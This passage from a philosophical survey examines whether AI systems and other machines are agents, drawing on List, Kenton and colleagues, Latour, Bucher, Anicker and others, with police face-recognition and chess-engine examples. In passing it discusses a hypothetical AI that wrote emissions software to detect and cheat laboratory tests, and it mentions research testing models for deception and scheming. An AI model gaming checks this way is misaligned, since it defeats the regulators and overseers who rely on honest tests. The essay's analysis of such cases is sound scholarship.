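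The police face matcher resembles the thermostat. Suppose officers stop checking alerts and start detaining everyone the software flags. A false alert now does much more harm, but at the loose setting the matcher still flags the same 18 people, because nothing in it depends on what happens after an alert. The staff could switch to the strict setting, and the engineers could retrain the software to make fewer false matches. The matcher passes the test only as part of a system that includes these people, who do all the adapting. In this case, a formal theory of machine agency leads to the same conclusion as Johnson and Verdicchio's account.

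An AI agent that replans is a harder case. Suppose a user asks it to get her to Leeds by noon. It tries to book a train, reads on the booking page that the train no longer stops there, and looks for a coach instead. A program with a fixed list of fallbacks could do the same, so the switch alone doesn't show that the agent is adapting. A better experiment would change what the agent's own actions do, for example by swapping two of its commands so that "cancel" makes a booking and "confirm" deletes it, and explaining the swap in its instructions. If the agent then uses "cancel" to book the coach, it is choosing commands for their effects, but if it keeps using "confirm", it is repeating a pattern from its training.

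Even if the agent uses the right command, whether it passes depends on what counts as its policy. The numbers that make up a language model usually stay fixed while it works, so its policy can be described as a single unchanging rule that turns everything it has read so far into the next action. Under that description, the agent fails because its policy never changes. But if its policy is the way it picks commands during this task, then the policy changed when the agent read about the swap, and it passes.

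*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this kind of ambiguity into a general objection. The procedure must distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, which determine how the variables depend on one another. But Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes something a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and their procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings. The paper also notes that the procedure is theoretical, and offers a definition that does not need the distinction.

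The objection is a good one against the claim that the test is purely mechanical. But we can sensibly choose between the descriptions of the AI agent by describing it as we would a person. When a traveller reads that her train is cancelled and heads for the coach station, we say that she changed her plan, not that she followed one lifelong rule for turning everything she has ever seen into movements. By the same standard, an AI agent that handles the swapped commands correctly passes the test, at least while it is working on the task.

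### Deterministic code and free will

List goes furthest of these writers in claiming that an AI system could have free will. It would have to meet three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action it could take. And it must have causal control, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

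List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. Sceptics reply that a language model only produces statistically likely text and may contradict itself from one prompt to the next. List answers with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that an accurate picture of the world is useful for predicting text, so a model could acquire one as a by-product of learning to predict. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual "space neurons" and "time neurons" in language models that reliably encoded coordinates in space and time. This is evidence of representation, but a system can represent the world without having desires.

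A computer running deterministic code seems to have no alternative possibilities, because its present state fixes what it does next. List replies that whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which one describes it. For example, a toy program might have four detailed states, where state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4. Described by the program's goals and actions, states 1 and 2 are both the state of wanting to reach Leeds and knowing of a train and a coach. State 3 is taking the train, and state 4 is taking the coach. The program's detailed state fixes which one it takes, but at the level of goals and actions, it can go on to take either.

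List thinks these alternatives are real, and not just a reflection of ignorance about the detailed state, because the best explanations of agents are at the higher level and presuppose options. An economist who explains why someone bought a bicycle assumes that the buyer could have bought something else. Having several possible futures at a higher level is not enough, since a weather map also leaves several futures open and nobody thinks that the weather chooses. The weather has no goals, so it fails the first condition.

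List explains causal control with the example of someone who raises an arm to vote yes in a committee. Without the intention to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, it would still have gone up. The exact pattern of firing neurons is too specific to make a difference in this way. For an AI system, the question is whether its goals and representations ever explain its actions better than the details of its computation do. If a travel agent program books a different coach whenever its record of the destination changes, but books the same one on different hardware, the record is a good candidate for what controls the booking.

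On Dennett's definition, agency seems to depend on the observer. List wants an account on which a system's capacities are real, so he treats the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as its definition. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, but doesn't give them the ability. If the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent, that is a reason to think it is one, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is a reason to believe in gravity. One can explain simple machines, such as a thermostat or a basic chess computer, perfectly well as mechanisms, so List sees no need to credit them with free will.

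For List, a system becomes a serious candidate for agency when it is so complex that explaining it without goals is practically infeasible, and what is feasible depends on people's tools. If engineers learned to trace a model's computations step by step, the case for its free will might weaken even though the model hadn't changed. List's view is still consistent, because evidence can change while the facts stay the same. But it means that people who need the intentional stance today may need it only because they lack a better explanation.

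List also answers Calderonio's point that a machine does nothing until someone starts it. A system that waits for a prompt may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. Some systems could also stay active for long periods. A military drone, for example, could watch a coastline and respond to threats nobody defined in advance.

Free will in this sense doesn't require unpredictability. List prefers non-alcoholic drinks and orders one at every restaurant, so friends can predict the order, but List still chooses it. This matters for Willson's suggestion about agency and control, because a machine could be an agent and still do exactly what its owner expects, or surprise everyone without being an agent.

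### What a program may still lack

The goals in all of these examples came from people. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a genuine agent needs norms of its own, and they use the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar to explain where such norms come from. The bacterium continually produces its own chemistry and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which makes it an individual. It would fall apart if it stopped doing this, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever any observer thinks. It also regulates its own exchange with the environment by swimming to where the sugar is. This last condition, which they call interactional asymmetry, excludes a hospital patient in a nurse's care, because the nurse is the one acting to meet the patient's needs.

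Barandiaran and Almendros think that the web of habits and commitments a person maintains can ground agency, as metabolism can. In their view, ChatGPT maintains nothing. People keep it running, and it is hard to say whether the system is the text, the network or the hardware. Its standard of success came from a formula that its developers used in training. It also mostly reacts to prompts, although Barandiaran and Almendros concede that AI agents, which feed a model's output back into it, partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry.

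As part of their evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros wrote in 2024 that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it. Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer now often correct themselves along the way, which weakens this evidence. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the standard by which the model corrects itself still came from its developers.

But the origin of a goal doesn't settle whether a system pursues it. A soldier who carries out an officer's order is still acting, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that agents can make other people's norms their own. Unlike the soldier, the program has nothing to lose, as far as anyone knows. That difference probably matters to whether one can reward a program or wrong it, but it matters much less to whether the program will find a way around an obstacle. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether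 a machine could efficiently complete tasks of many steps without genuine agency. AI agents now complete such tasks, and they do not maintain themselves as organisms do. So either a machine can complete these tasks without genuine agency, or agency does not require self-maintenance.

Figà-Talamanca uses the octopus arm as a counterexample to Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an arm fetches food, its own nerves determine where it bends, without instructions from the brain. It also seems to store learned patterns of movement. The arm is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but Figà-Talamanca denies that it is an agent. We can call its movement fetching only because the food ends up at the octopus's mouth. If a severed arm made the same movement,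 it might as well be twitching. Likewise, software in a car is driving only because someone wants to go somewhere, and without that person it merely processes information about routes.

A sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of running a ship, yet sailors are agents. Figà-Talamanca replies that an observer can recognise a sailor's steering or calculating as purposeful even in isolation, whereas a compass needle's movement means nothing without a user. This reply is a problem for the case against AI agents, because the software in the Leeds example resembles the sailor more than the compass in this respect. Someone who read the log of the trip, with its searches, abandoned train and switch to a coach, could tell what the software was trying to do without knowing who had asked for it.

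Figà-Talamanca also requires "functional unity", which means that the same system both generates its goals and pursues them. The octopus as a whole does this, but neither its arm nor its brain does so alone. An AI agent generates small goals, such as finding a coach, but only to serve a larger goal it was given. How much this counts against its being an agent depends on whether one thinks the sailor would stop being an agent if all his goals came from the captain. He would be a strange agent, but he still seems to be one when he steers around a rock.

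Keshet argues that drawing a word at random is not choosing it. This would refute anyone who located a model's choice in the draw, but List does not locate it there. Suppose a model gives the command "book" a probability of 99% when the user wants a ticket and 1% when she wants a refund. Whether the model outputs "book" then depends almost entirely on the user's request, not on the random draw. Operators can also switch off the randomness so that the model always outputs the most likely word. That wouldn't make the model an agent, but it shows that the dispute is not really about sampling.

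Keshet argues that nothing in a language model amounts to a commitment. A person who deliberately deceives a friend can defend the lie or regret it, while a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has taken no position on anything. On Keshet's account, a language model takes no position either. It may assert that people ought to keep their promises, later justify breaking them, and treat neither statement as binding. Predicting a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs does not give it any. Dennett would reply that having beliefs involves nothing more than being predictable in this way. List would disagree with Dennett but still count successful prediction as evidence of beliefs. The promise example is at least partly testable. People contradict themselves too, but they usually feel some pressure to resolve a contradiction when someone points it out, and researchers can check whether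 a model's later behaviour changes in a comparable way. For Keshet, such a change would not be enough, because the commitment would also have to mean something to the model.

### Acting without being responsible

Keshet concludes that language models are not morally responsible, and most people who hold the machine-agency view agree. Floridi and Sanders separate the morality of an agent's actions from the agent's responsibility. They define morality by a threshold on something observable. An agent is good if all its actions satisfy the threshold and evil if any of them does not. If the threshold for a trading program is a maximum daily loss, a program that exceeds it once is evil in this sense, although nobody could sensibly reproach it.

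Treating a program as an agent has a practical use, since an operator can judge that the program did wrong and withdraw it before anyone has worked out which people are at fault. But as Figà-Talamanca objects, one can recognise that a technology's behaviour matters morally without calling the technology an agent. Manufacturers recall faulty brakes because they are unsafe, and "unsafe" would be a better word for the program too.

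List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly make choices and control what they do, but they largely lack this capacity, so they can have free will without being morally responsible for their actions. List thinks AI systems might eventually become candidates for responsibility, and doesn't treat consciousness as a condition of free will.

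Chan and colleagues argue that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility away from people. They compare the people behind the system to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. By the same reasoning, whoever let in the electrician who stole a client's watch may be partly responsible for the theft if there had been earlier complaints about the electrician. People who think some algorithmic systems are agents can likewise hold a company responsible for harm caused by an AI agent it released after worrying test results.

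People who hold this view can also reach a different verdict on Johnson and Verdicchio's imagined future Volkswagen, whose AI supposedly wrote the cheating software without intending to cheat. Under the definition that Kenton and colleagues propose, the test is whether the AI would have written different software if it had known that regulators measured emissions on the road. If so, it chose the cheating software for what the software would achieve, and in that sense it acted. The finished software did not act, because it would keep checking for laboratory tests even after regulators had abandoned them. The managers would still be accountable for setting the goal and never asking how the AI would reach it.

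## The view that agency is spread across people and machines

People who hold the distributed view think that the officer, the camera, the watchlist and the software together produced the stop in the shopping street. By contrast, people who argue over whether the police or the software picked out the stranger assume that the action belongs to one or the other. Many supporters of the distributed view draw on actor-network theory, an approach to sociology that Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and others developed in Paris in the early 1980s.

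Latour counted anything that changes a state of affairs as an actor. Timaite and Castelle explain in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that this definition makes agency an empirical question. A researcher asks whether the work would go differently without a hammer, not whether the hammer has intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio could accept that much, since they granted the Volkswagen software causal agency in nearly the same sense, but they would disagree with actor-network theorists about what happens when actors combine.

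### A door closer and an airline

*Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) describes a notice posted on the door of a Paris research centre one freezing February day, saying that the door closer was on strike. Latour suggests working out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do without it. Without hinges, visitors would have to break through the wall and then rebuild it. With hinges they only have to push, but they leave the door open behind them. The centre could train every visitor to close it, or pay a porter, who might fall asleep. A mechanical closer does the porter's job, and Latour calls this transfer of work delegation.

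The closer also changes what people have to do, which Latour calls "prescription", a term borrowed from Madeleine Akrich. If a strong spring slams the door, visitors who don't know about it get bloody noses. A hydraulic piston shuts the door gently, but it takes its energy from each visitor's push, so Latour's small nephews and grandmother could not get in unaided. The obstacle came from the piston, the wish for a warm building and the strength of the people at the door, and presumably nobody had decided to keep out children and old women.

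Callon made a similar point about aviation, which Jaton and Vinck (2022) quote at the start of *Politicizing algorithms by other means*. He said that an aircraft doesn't fly on its own, because Air France makes it fly. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), Latour writes that the US Air Force flies and B-52 bombers do not, and that flying is a property of an association that includes airports and ticket counters. This is more convincing as a claim about air travel than about flight itself. A daily service to New York exists only while crews, runways, fuel and ticket sales all continue, but the claim is literally false of a plane in the air, which stays up if the ticket counter closes. Which things count as actors therefore depends on the outcome we want to explain.

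In the same chapter, Latour makes the more ambitious claim that a person and a tool together can have a goal that the person did not have before. He calls this change "translation". For example, someone who only wanted to injure an enemy may want to kill once they are holding a gun. Latour therefore rejects both the slogan of campaigners against unrestricted gun sales, that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association's reply that people do. If translation happens often, one can't explain what people do with a tool by what they wanted before they had it. The gun is only an illustration, though, and how often tools change people's goals is a question for psychologists.

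### Software that its users help to shape

The media scholar Taina Bucher (2018) applies these ideas to online platforms in *If... Then*, arguing that an algorithm's power does not lie in its code alone. In 2016, critics disputed whether software or human editors had biased Facebook's list of trending news. Bucher thought it misleading to trace the action to a single source. Asking whether the human or the algorithm is biased assumes a boundary between them, and Bucher sees no such boundary in practice because people constantly make and maintain the algorithm.

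Netflix shows how hard it is to find the boundary between human and machine agency. According to the company's account from 2015, which Bucher cites, its recommendations came from at least eight algorithms. Netflix also tested new versions on its customers, often five to ten versions at a time, for two to six months. In such tests, a company shows different versions to different groups and keeps the one that performs best. Engineers write the versions without knowing which will perform best, and viewers determine the result through their behaviour, usually without knowing that they are part of a test.

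Questions about bias still make sense on this view. If two teams of editors receive the same stories from the same software and one team rejects far more conservative stories, an experiment can measure the difference the editors made. Bucher's argument is stronger against people who want to attribute the whole result to either the editors or the software. In the chapter *Neither Black nor Box*, Bucher proposes asking when agency is mobilised and on whose behalf, instead of what it is and where it is located.

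Bucher's study of Scandinavian newsrooms follows the process inside a workplace. According to *Taina Bucher, If . . . Then* (Cao, 2019), a review of Bucher's book, journalists were sceptical when these newsrooms adopted algorithmic tools such as Chartbeat, which tracks how readers respond to articles, but later came to treat the tools as normal. The tools improved workflow and made new kinds of journalism possible. Journalists also objected when they thought that heavy use of algorithms threatened professional ethics or democratic values, and these doubts led them to re-examine norms they had taken for granted. Their instincts now had to include a sense of "how the machine works" as well as gut feeling.

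Human and material agency interlock here because each sets conditions for the other. Suppose an editor decides to rewrite a headline partly because she expects the software to show the new version to more people. If readers then click on it, the software uses their clicks in its next ranking. Cao reports a similar loop among users of Facebook and Twitter, who acted on their ideas of what the algorithms favored and thereby changed the algorithms.

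The newsroom study is good evidence that people and software change each other, but weaker evidence that we can't tell their contributions apart. Two colleagues who have worked together for twenty years have also changed each other's habits, but we can usually still tell which of them wrote a letter.

### Ten errors that nobody chose

The best argument for the distributed view is that it can explain outcomes that no designer, operator or program would have produced alone. At the loose setting, the invented police camera wrongly flagged ten strangers. A watchlist a tenth as long would have produced about one such error, and so would the full list with a program that confused faces a tenth as often. By this reckoning, the length of the list accounts for about nine of the ten errors, and the weakness of the program also accounts for about nine. These shares add up to about eighteen, so the ten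 errors can't be divided between the two causes in this way.

Even with more data, nobody could say how many of the ten errors came from the program and how many came from the officers who compiled the list, because the two factors multiply. It is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

None of the participants had picked these ten people either. The engineers had never seen the list, and the officers who compiled it didn't know who would be shopping that afternoon. On the distributed view, the whole arrangement of people and machines selected the eighteen faces.

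Like the door closer, the arrangement also requires something of people. Anyone who looks enough like a person on the list may have to prove who they are, and even that may not be enough, as Thompson found in London. A police force could impose this burden on people with common faces without anyone having proposed it.

A field study of cameras on a school campus, published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, describes how confusing a face-recognition network can be from the inside. In one day, the network logged thousands of observations of a researcher, about one every second. It recorded an unknown grey-haired man as 1.8 metres tall at an entrance, 1.9 metres in one hallway and 1.8 metres in another. The study suggests that judgements and decisions were perhaps being made at many points in the network. But a decision that is hard to locate wasn't necessarily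 made in many places. An engineer with access to the system might have traced the extra ten centimetres to one badly mounted camera.

The distributed view explains most when the factors belong to parties who don't coordinate, such as a vendor that never sees the watchlist and a police force that never sees the training data. But if one person chooses both the width and the length of a field, its area is that person's doing, even though it can't be divided between the two measurements. A police force that buys the software, compiles the watchlist and sets the threshold is in much the same position.

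### Whether a network hides the powerful

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues object to this vocabulary in *Moral agency without responsibility?* and want to use the word "agent" only for humans. They accept that computers have moral effects, but argue that we can do justice to both those effects and human responsibility only if we distinguish between different kinds of entity and causation. The example of the shadow that may have fallen across the woman's face supports their argument. If it did, and it made a difference, then the shadow was an actor by Latour's definition, just like the officer. But unlike the shadow, the officer can be asked why he stopped her, and a good objection might change his mind.

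Latour denied that people and things are the same. He meant that researchers should not assume at the outset that only human contributions matter. This is sensible advice, but by the end of an investigation they need to distinguish the officer from the shadow, and the definition of an actor doesn't help them do so.

In 1994 the sociologist Monica Casper objected on political grounds that attributing agency to nonhumans may deflect attention from human accountability and from the power people have in structuring social relations, as Timaite and Castelle summarise her argument. She also objected that actor-network theory leaves the categories of "human" and "nonhuman" largely unexamined, although deciding who or what belongs in them is itself an exercise of power. A police spokesman could use the theory's language to say, truthfully, that "a complex network" had produced a wrongful stop, and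 so avoid naming the person who set the threshold.

Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, who share much of the distributed view, developed the point in 2016 in a discussion of autonomous weapons. According to Timaite and Castelle, Suchman and Weber treat autonomy as an effect of how people talk about machines and of the practices that connect or separate people and machines, rather than as a capacity built into a machine. But they insist on spelling out how humans and machines differ. A report on an unlawful strike could accurately list both the commander and the missile as participants, yet leave out that only the commander could have refused.

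Defenders can reply that describing a network doesn't excuse anyone in it. Fritz and colleagues reject the theory, but they list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system harms someone: the system, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms. All but the system are people or organisations. In the police camera case, an inquiry that started from this list would question more people than one that started from the officer in the street. It would also find that some participants, such as those whose photographs trained the software, may not know they took part.

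Adding a participant also doesn't have to reduce what the others answer for. If two burglars carry off a safe that neither could lift alone, a court doesn't treat each as having committed half a burglary. Latour's wording is a problem here because *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* concludes that actants, his term for human and nonhuman actors, must share responsibility for an action. A gun can't answer for its share, so if that share is subtracted from the gunman's, Casper's worry is justified. Defenders of the theory should therefore read "responsibility" here as causal contribution and keep blame separate.

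Latour also answered the complaint about power by arguing that sociologists too often use power as an explanation when they ought to explain it. Baboons have little besides social skills to maintain their standing, so they have to renew it in one encounter after another. People can make power last by building it into things. A watchlist of 18,000 faces is power of this kind, since no officer could remember so many people, and the list still works when the officers who compiled it have gone home. Describing such objects can therefore help explain how an institution keeps its power over people.

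The reply succeeds if the description includes what each participant could have changed. The staff could have raised the threshold, and the commander could have chosen another street. The woman could at most have taken a different route, and only if she had known about the camera. The critics are right about descriptions that only list the participants, because these leave out such differences.

### Control without a centre

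Latour describes two myths about technology as mirror images of each other. In one, a tool is neutral and completely under human control. In the other, technology follows a destiny of its own that no human can master. Someone who believes the first myth may well adopt the second when a tool does something unexpected, because they take the surprise to mean that control has passed to the machine. On the distributed view, nobody had complete control to begin with. The staff who set the threshold influence how many alerts there will be but not who walks past. The officer can ignore an alert but can't see the faces that the software didn't flag.

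People may also lose control gradually. The list grows by a few hundred names, an update shifts the similarity scores, and busy officers begin to check alerts less carefully. Each change is small and has its own reasons. After a year, the police may be stopping many more strangers than anyone intended, and an inquiry could not identify any single decision as the mistake.

This bears on Willson's suggestion about agency and control. If agency is spread across people and technology, anyone who locates it in only one of them overlooks part of what there is to fear. Jaton and Vinck draw on Malte Ziewitz to describe a related loop, which he called a drama. People regard algorithms as powerful and want to regulate them, then find them inscrutable, which makes them seem even more powerful. Jaton and Vinck partly blame the standard definition of an algorithm as a computerised method for solving problems,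 because it gives the public little to argue about. They want historians and ethnographers to show how people actually make algorithms, so that the public has something definite to dispute.

Such studies might not reassure anyone. A woman who learns that eight parties contributed to her being stopped may be more worried than if one bad officer were responsible, since she could complain about an officer. But one person can sometimes stop a system even when no one person controls what it does. It takes a whole airline to fly passengers to New York, but one pilot can refuse to take off. Similarly, the commander who sent the camera to the shopping street can have it switched off, although nobody could have chosen the eighteen faces. Nobody has that power over a face-recognition program that anyone can download, because each user can shut down only their own copy.

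## The view that agency is something observers grant

On the ascription view, something is an agent because people treat it as one. The sociologists Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski proposed a theory of this kind in 2024. According to Timaite and Castelle, the three asked how people tell agents from non-agents and when people start treating an AI system as an agent accountable for its actions, rather than what agency "really" is. They call this the social licensing of agency. Only those with the standing to license agency can do so or, in their words, "not all entities can grant agency".

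Timaite and Castelle give the example of California, which allowed driverless cars to operate within limits and later revoked a permission. A car can lose its permit without any change to its software. If agency consists of capacities, the car keeps its agency, but on the ascription view it loses the standing that made it an agent on the road.

### What chess players grant their computers

In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) applied the theory to professional chess, using transcripts of about 271 hours of commentary on 11 top tournaments between 2013 and 2024. The commentators spoke 158 times of what the engine or computer "says", although chess engines usually produce no language. They also said that it "thinks" (17 times), "likes" (16) or "wants" (8) something. The most common word, "says", is weak evidence that anyone regards an engine as an agent, because people also say that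 a clock "says" half past three, but "wants" is better evidence.

Anicker distinguishes weak agents, whose behaviour others interpret as guided by goals and plans, from strong agents, who can also decide what counts as competent work in a field. In art, for example, critics and collectors help decide who is an artist. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess computers were still mostly weak agents, because grandmasters could correct their judgement of slow, strategic positions. That changed after 2017, when programs that had learned by playing against themselves surpassed people at judging these positions too. Broadcasts now measure a player's "accuracy" by how closely the moves match the engine's. Commentators who want to praise a move that the engine rates poorly call it good "practically speaking", as they did 24 times in the transcripts.

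Anicker concludes that engines are now the only strong agents in judging whether a move is objectively good. Players can still switch an engine off, but they no longer have the standing to overrule its judgment. A machine can therefore gain authority over people without developing wishes of its own or escaping their control.

### Agents in research papers and in grammar

Timaite and Castelle examined how AI researchers use the word "agent". They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most cited works, and followed citations in both directions. They compared six exemplary definitions from the 1990s, using a grid based on the work of the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Half of the grid covers flexibility, which means whether an agent controls its behaviour, designs that behaviour to achieve something and anticipates how others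 will react. The other half covers accountability, which means whether others praise or blame the agent and whether it has rights and duties.

All six definitions included control and design. Only the one by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi included anticipation or any form of accountability, in this case duty. Researchers also disagreed about "autonomy". In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called a system autonomous if it could operate successfully in many environments, given time to adapt. The roboticist Tim Smithers called a system autonomous if it steered itself in ways an observer could not predict. A dependable delivery robot could therefore be autonomous by the textbook's definition but not by Smithers's.

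Six hand-picked definitions can't show how common a usage was. Leaving out accountability is a flaw only if agency requires it, which is what Timaite and Castelle want to establish. An engineer who calls anything with sensors and motors an "agent" may just be using a technical term.

Timaite and Castelle also argue that it is incoherent to speak of AI systems with "increasing agency", as Chan and colleagues do. Timaite and Castelle see agency as a relation between a thing and the people who hold it to account, so a model can't contain a growing amount of it. This goes too far, because they also write that people increasingly ascribe agency to language models, so something can increase even on their account. The features that Chan and colleagues list, such as planning far ahead, can also increase, whatever we call them. It seems right to make the narrower complaint that calling a model "more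 agentic" leaves out who treats it as an agent, and for what purpose.

Like Wasserziehr, they suspect that such talk helps companies escape blame. They warn in particular that legal personhood for AI agents would allow "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do. The incentive is plausible, but they don't document a firm that has escaped blame this way.

Grammar provides a different kind of evidence. In English, "the boy" has the same form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Languages with ergative case marking use different forms for the boy who throws something and the boy who falls. The anthropologist Alessandro Duranti found that such markers in Samoan can reveal whom speakers regard as an agent. English speakers can more easily leave the agent out, as in "mistakes were made".

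These markers are useful to researchers because speakers produce them without being asked about agency. They show that people sort participants into agents and others, but not that the sorting makes anything an agent. Many languages also mark whether an event is in the past, but the event would be in the past without the marking.

### One thermostat in two frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a related conclusion from reinforcement learning. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of minimal agency into four conditions: a system must have a boundary, start its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine, and they call these four choices together a reference frame.

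Their main example is a thermostat. Suppose the thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. Two people could describe it as follows.

| Choice | Generous frame | Strict frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The wall unit and the heating it controls | The wall unit alone |
| Source of action | The causal model starts with the room's temperature, so the thermostat starts the heating | The model includes the resident who chose the setting, so the action starts with her |
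| Goal | "Keep the room near 20°C" predicts what the thermostat does | It would have to look for another way to warm the room if the heating failed |
| Adaptation | Any change in output when the temperature changes | A change in the rule that links temperature to output |

The thermostat counts as an agent in the generous frame but not in the strict one, even though the two people agree on exactly how it is wired.

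In the argument about goals, the most interesting of the four, Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A rock can have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C can have the goal of setting the room to 20°C. Mathematics doesn't exclude such descriptions. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for every outcome fits anything the system does, because if all outcomes are worth the same, every action is optimal. To distinguish meaningful goals from empty ones, an observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's question of whether it is useful to describe the system as having that goal.

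Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough.

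Even applying this test involves some choices. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats", which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Perhaps the difference is memory. At 20°C, the thermostat in the example could be heating or not, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. Someone who describes it as having a single switching point would miss this. But neither description puts it in Class III, so it isn't an agent under either one.

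Abel and colleagues may be right that every measurement of agency needs a frame, but it doesn't follow that sensible frames will give different results for every system. An adult human probably counts as an agent in all of them and a rock in none. We can also criticise a frame for what it implies about other cases. If the thermostat isn't the source of its actions because the resident chose the setting, then an employee who follows instructions isn't the source of hers either. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open how to choose one well and offer no formal proof of their claim.

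Frame-dependence is also different from the ascription view. A passenger on a train is still relative to the carriage and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Neither speed depends on what anyone believes, and a passenger who reports 40 km/h relative to the track is wrong. In the same way, once two people agree on a frame, they can both be wrong about whether the thermostat is an agent in it. The comparison makes Abel and colleagues' view look stronger than it is, because physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames and nobody has one for agency.

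### Whether an attribution can be mistaken

Eighteenth-century audiences watched a chess-playing automaton, the Mechanical Turk, beat human opponents. They thought the machine was playing, but a man hidden under the table was choosing the moves. Kasparov suspected something similar in 1997 and accused IBM of letting a human help Deep Blue, but he never proved it. Anicker is less interested in whether the charge was correct than in the fact that Kasparov could plausibly make it. But it counted as an accusation only because everyone assumed there was a fact about who had chosen the move.

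Such cases create a dilemma for the ascription view. If people can be mistaken about who acted, agency depends on more than what they attribute. If they can't, a company that convinces everyone that its product acts by itself has not misdescribed the product. Timaite and Castelle seem to hold both that people can be mistaken and that they can't. They write that language models are agents, but only for the researchers who test them for deception and scheming. Yet they also compare these researchers to diviners among the Azande of central Africa, who search for hidden intentions that they already assume exist, and this comparison makes sense only if the researchers are wrong.

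Defenders of the view could reply that agency is like money. A banknote is money only because people accept it, but someone who accepts a forgery has still made a mistake, because the central bank didn't issue the note. Likewise, a customer can mistake a program for an agent when the courts and the wider public have granted it no such status. Critics can therefore object when a company claims a status that its product doesn't yet have, but they lose this objection once the company has persuaded the courts and the public.

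Another reply is that an attribution of agency is mistaken if it doesn't last. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of linguistic agency soon fades when people talk to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, but persists with large language models. By this test, people were wrong about ELIZA and may be right about current models. But an impression can also last because someone has designed the product well. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, expect market pressure to produce AI systems that fool people in ways that are increasingly hard to detect. The test would therefore have to include examining how the system works, and the findings would then decide whether the attribution is correct.

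The best reply is to judge claims about agency by their consequences instead of their truth. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) dismisses the question of what an AI truly is and asks which obligations would be most useful for solving concrete problems. Legislators arguably treat companies as legal persons for this kind of reason. On this view, a critic can oppose calling a product an agent because the label would leave injured customers with nobody to sue. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) raises a difficulty about a related status, deserving moral concern. If a system deserves moral concern whenever people perceive that it does, whoever designs its interface can in effect confer that status. A pragmatist can condemn such a design for its effects, but some of those effects, such as people trusting a product with work it can't do, arise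 because people believe something false about it.

Timaite and Castelle's grid suggests a better solution, though it means giving up part of the view. A product has or lacks the capacities listed under flexibility whatever anyone thinks, but people do confer the blame, rights and duties listed under accountability. If a firm says that its delivery robot finds its own way when staff are steering it from an office, the claim is false even if everyone believes it. But a firm that says the robot should take the blame for a collision is proposing a rule, which the public can reject.

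The chess engines fit this division. In April 2025, the best engine had an estimated rating of 3,642, while no human had ever exceeded 2,882. Players gave the engines authority, but they did so because the engines were stronger, which anyone could test by playing them. If players had deferred to a program that lost to beginners, it would have had the same authority without deserving it.

The division also affects how we should interpret Willson's suggestion about agency and control. Someone who fears that a police camera makes up its own list of suspects is wrong about the watchlist, however many people share the belief. But the fear that courts will treat the camera's alerts as beyond question could come true, because people can grant the alerts that status.

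### Who stopped the woman in the shopping street

Suppose the woman wrongly flagged by the hypothetical police camera sues over the stop. In its brochure, the vendor promised software that "finds suspects", but in court it says that the software only supplies a score and that officers decide. The police say that the system identified her. The woman blames the officer who stopped her. The court names the police force because it is legally responsible.

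The ascription view explains this scene well. The vendor wants customers to regard its product as an agent and the judge to regard it as a tool. The parties also have unequal power to enforce their descriptions. The court can order the police to pay compensation, but the woman's description has no such effect unless the court accepts it.

A court could in principle also name the software as a legal agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency, so one can consider legal agency for an AI system without assuming it is a moral agent. Whether to grant that status would be a legal decision, which inspecting the software could inform but not replace.

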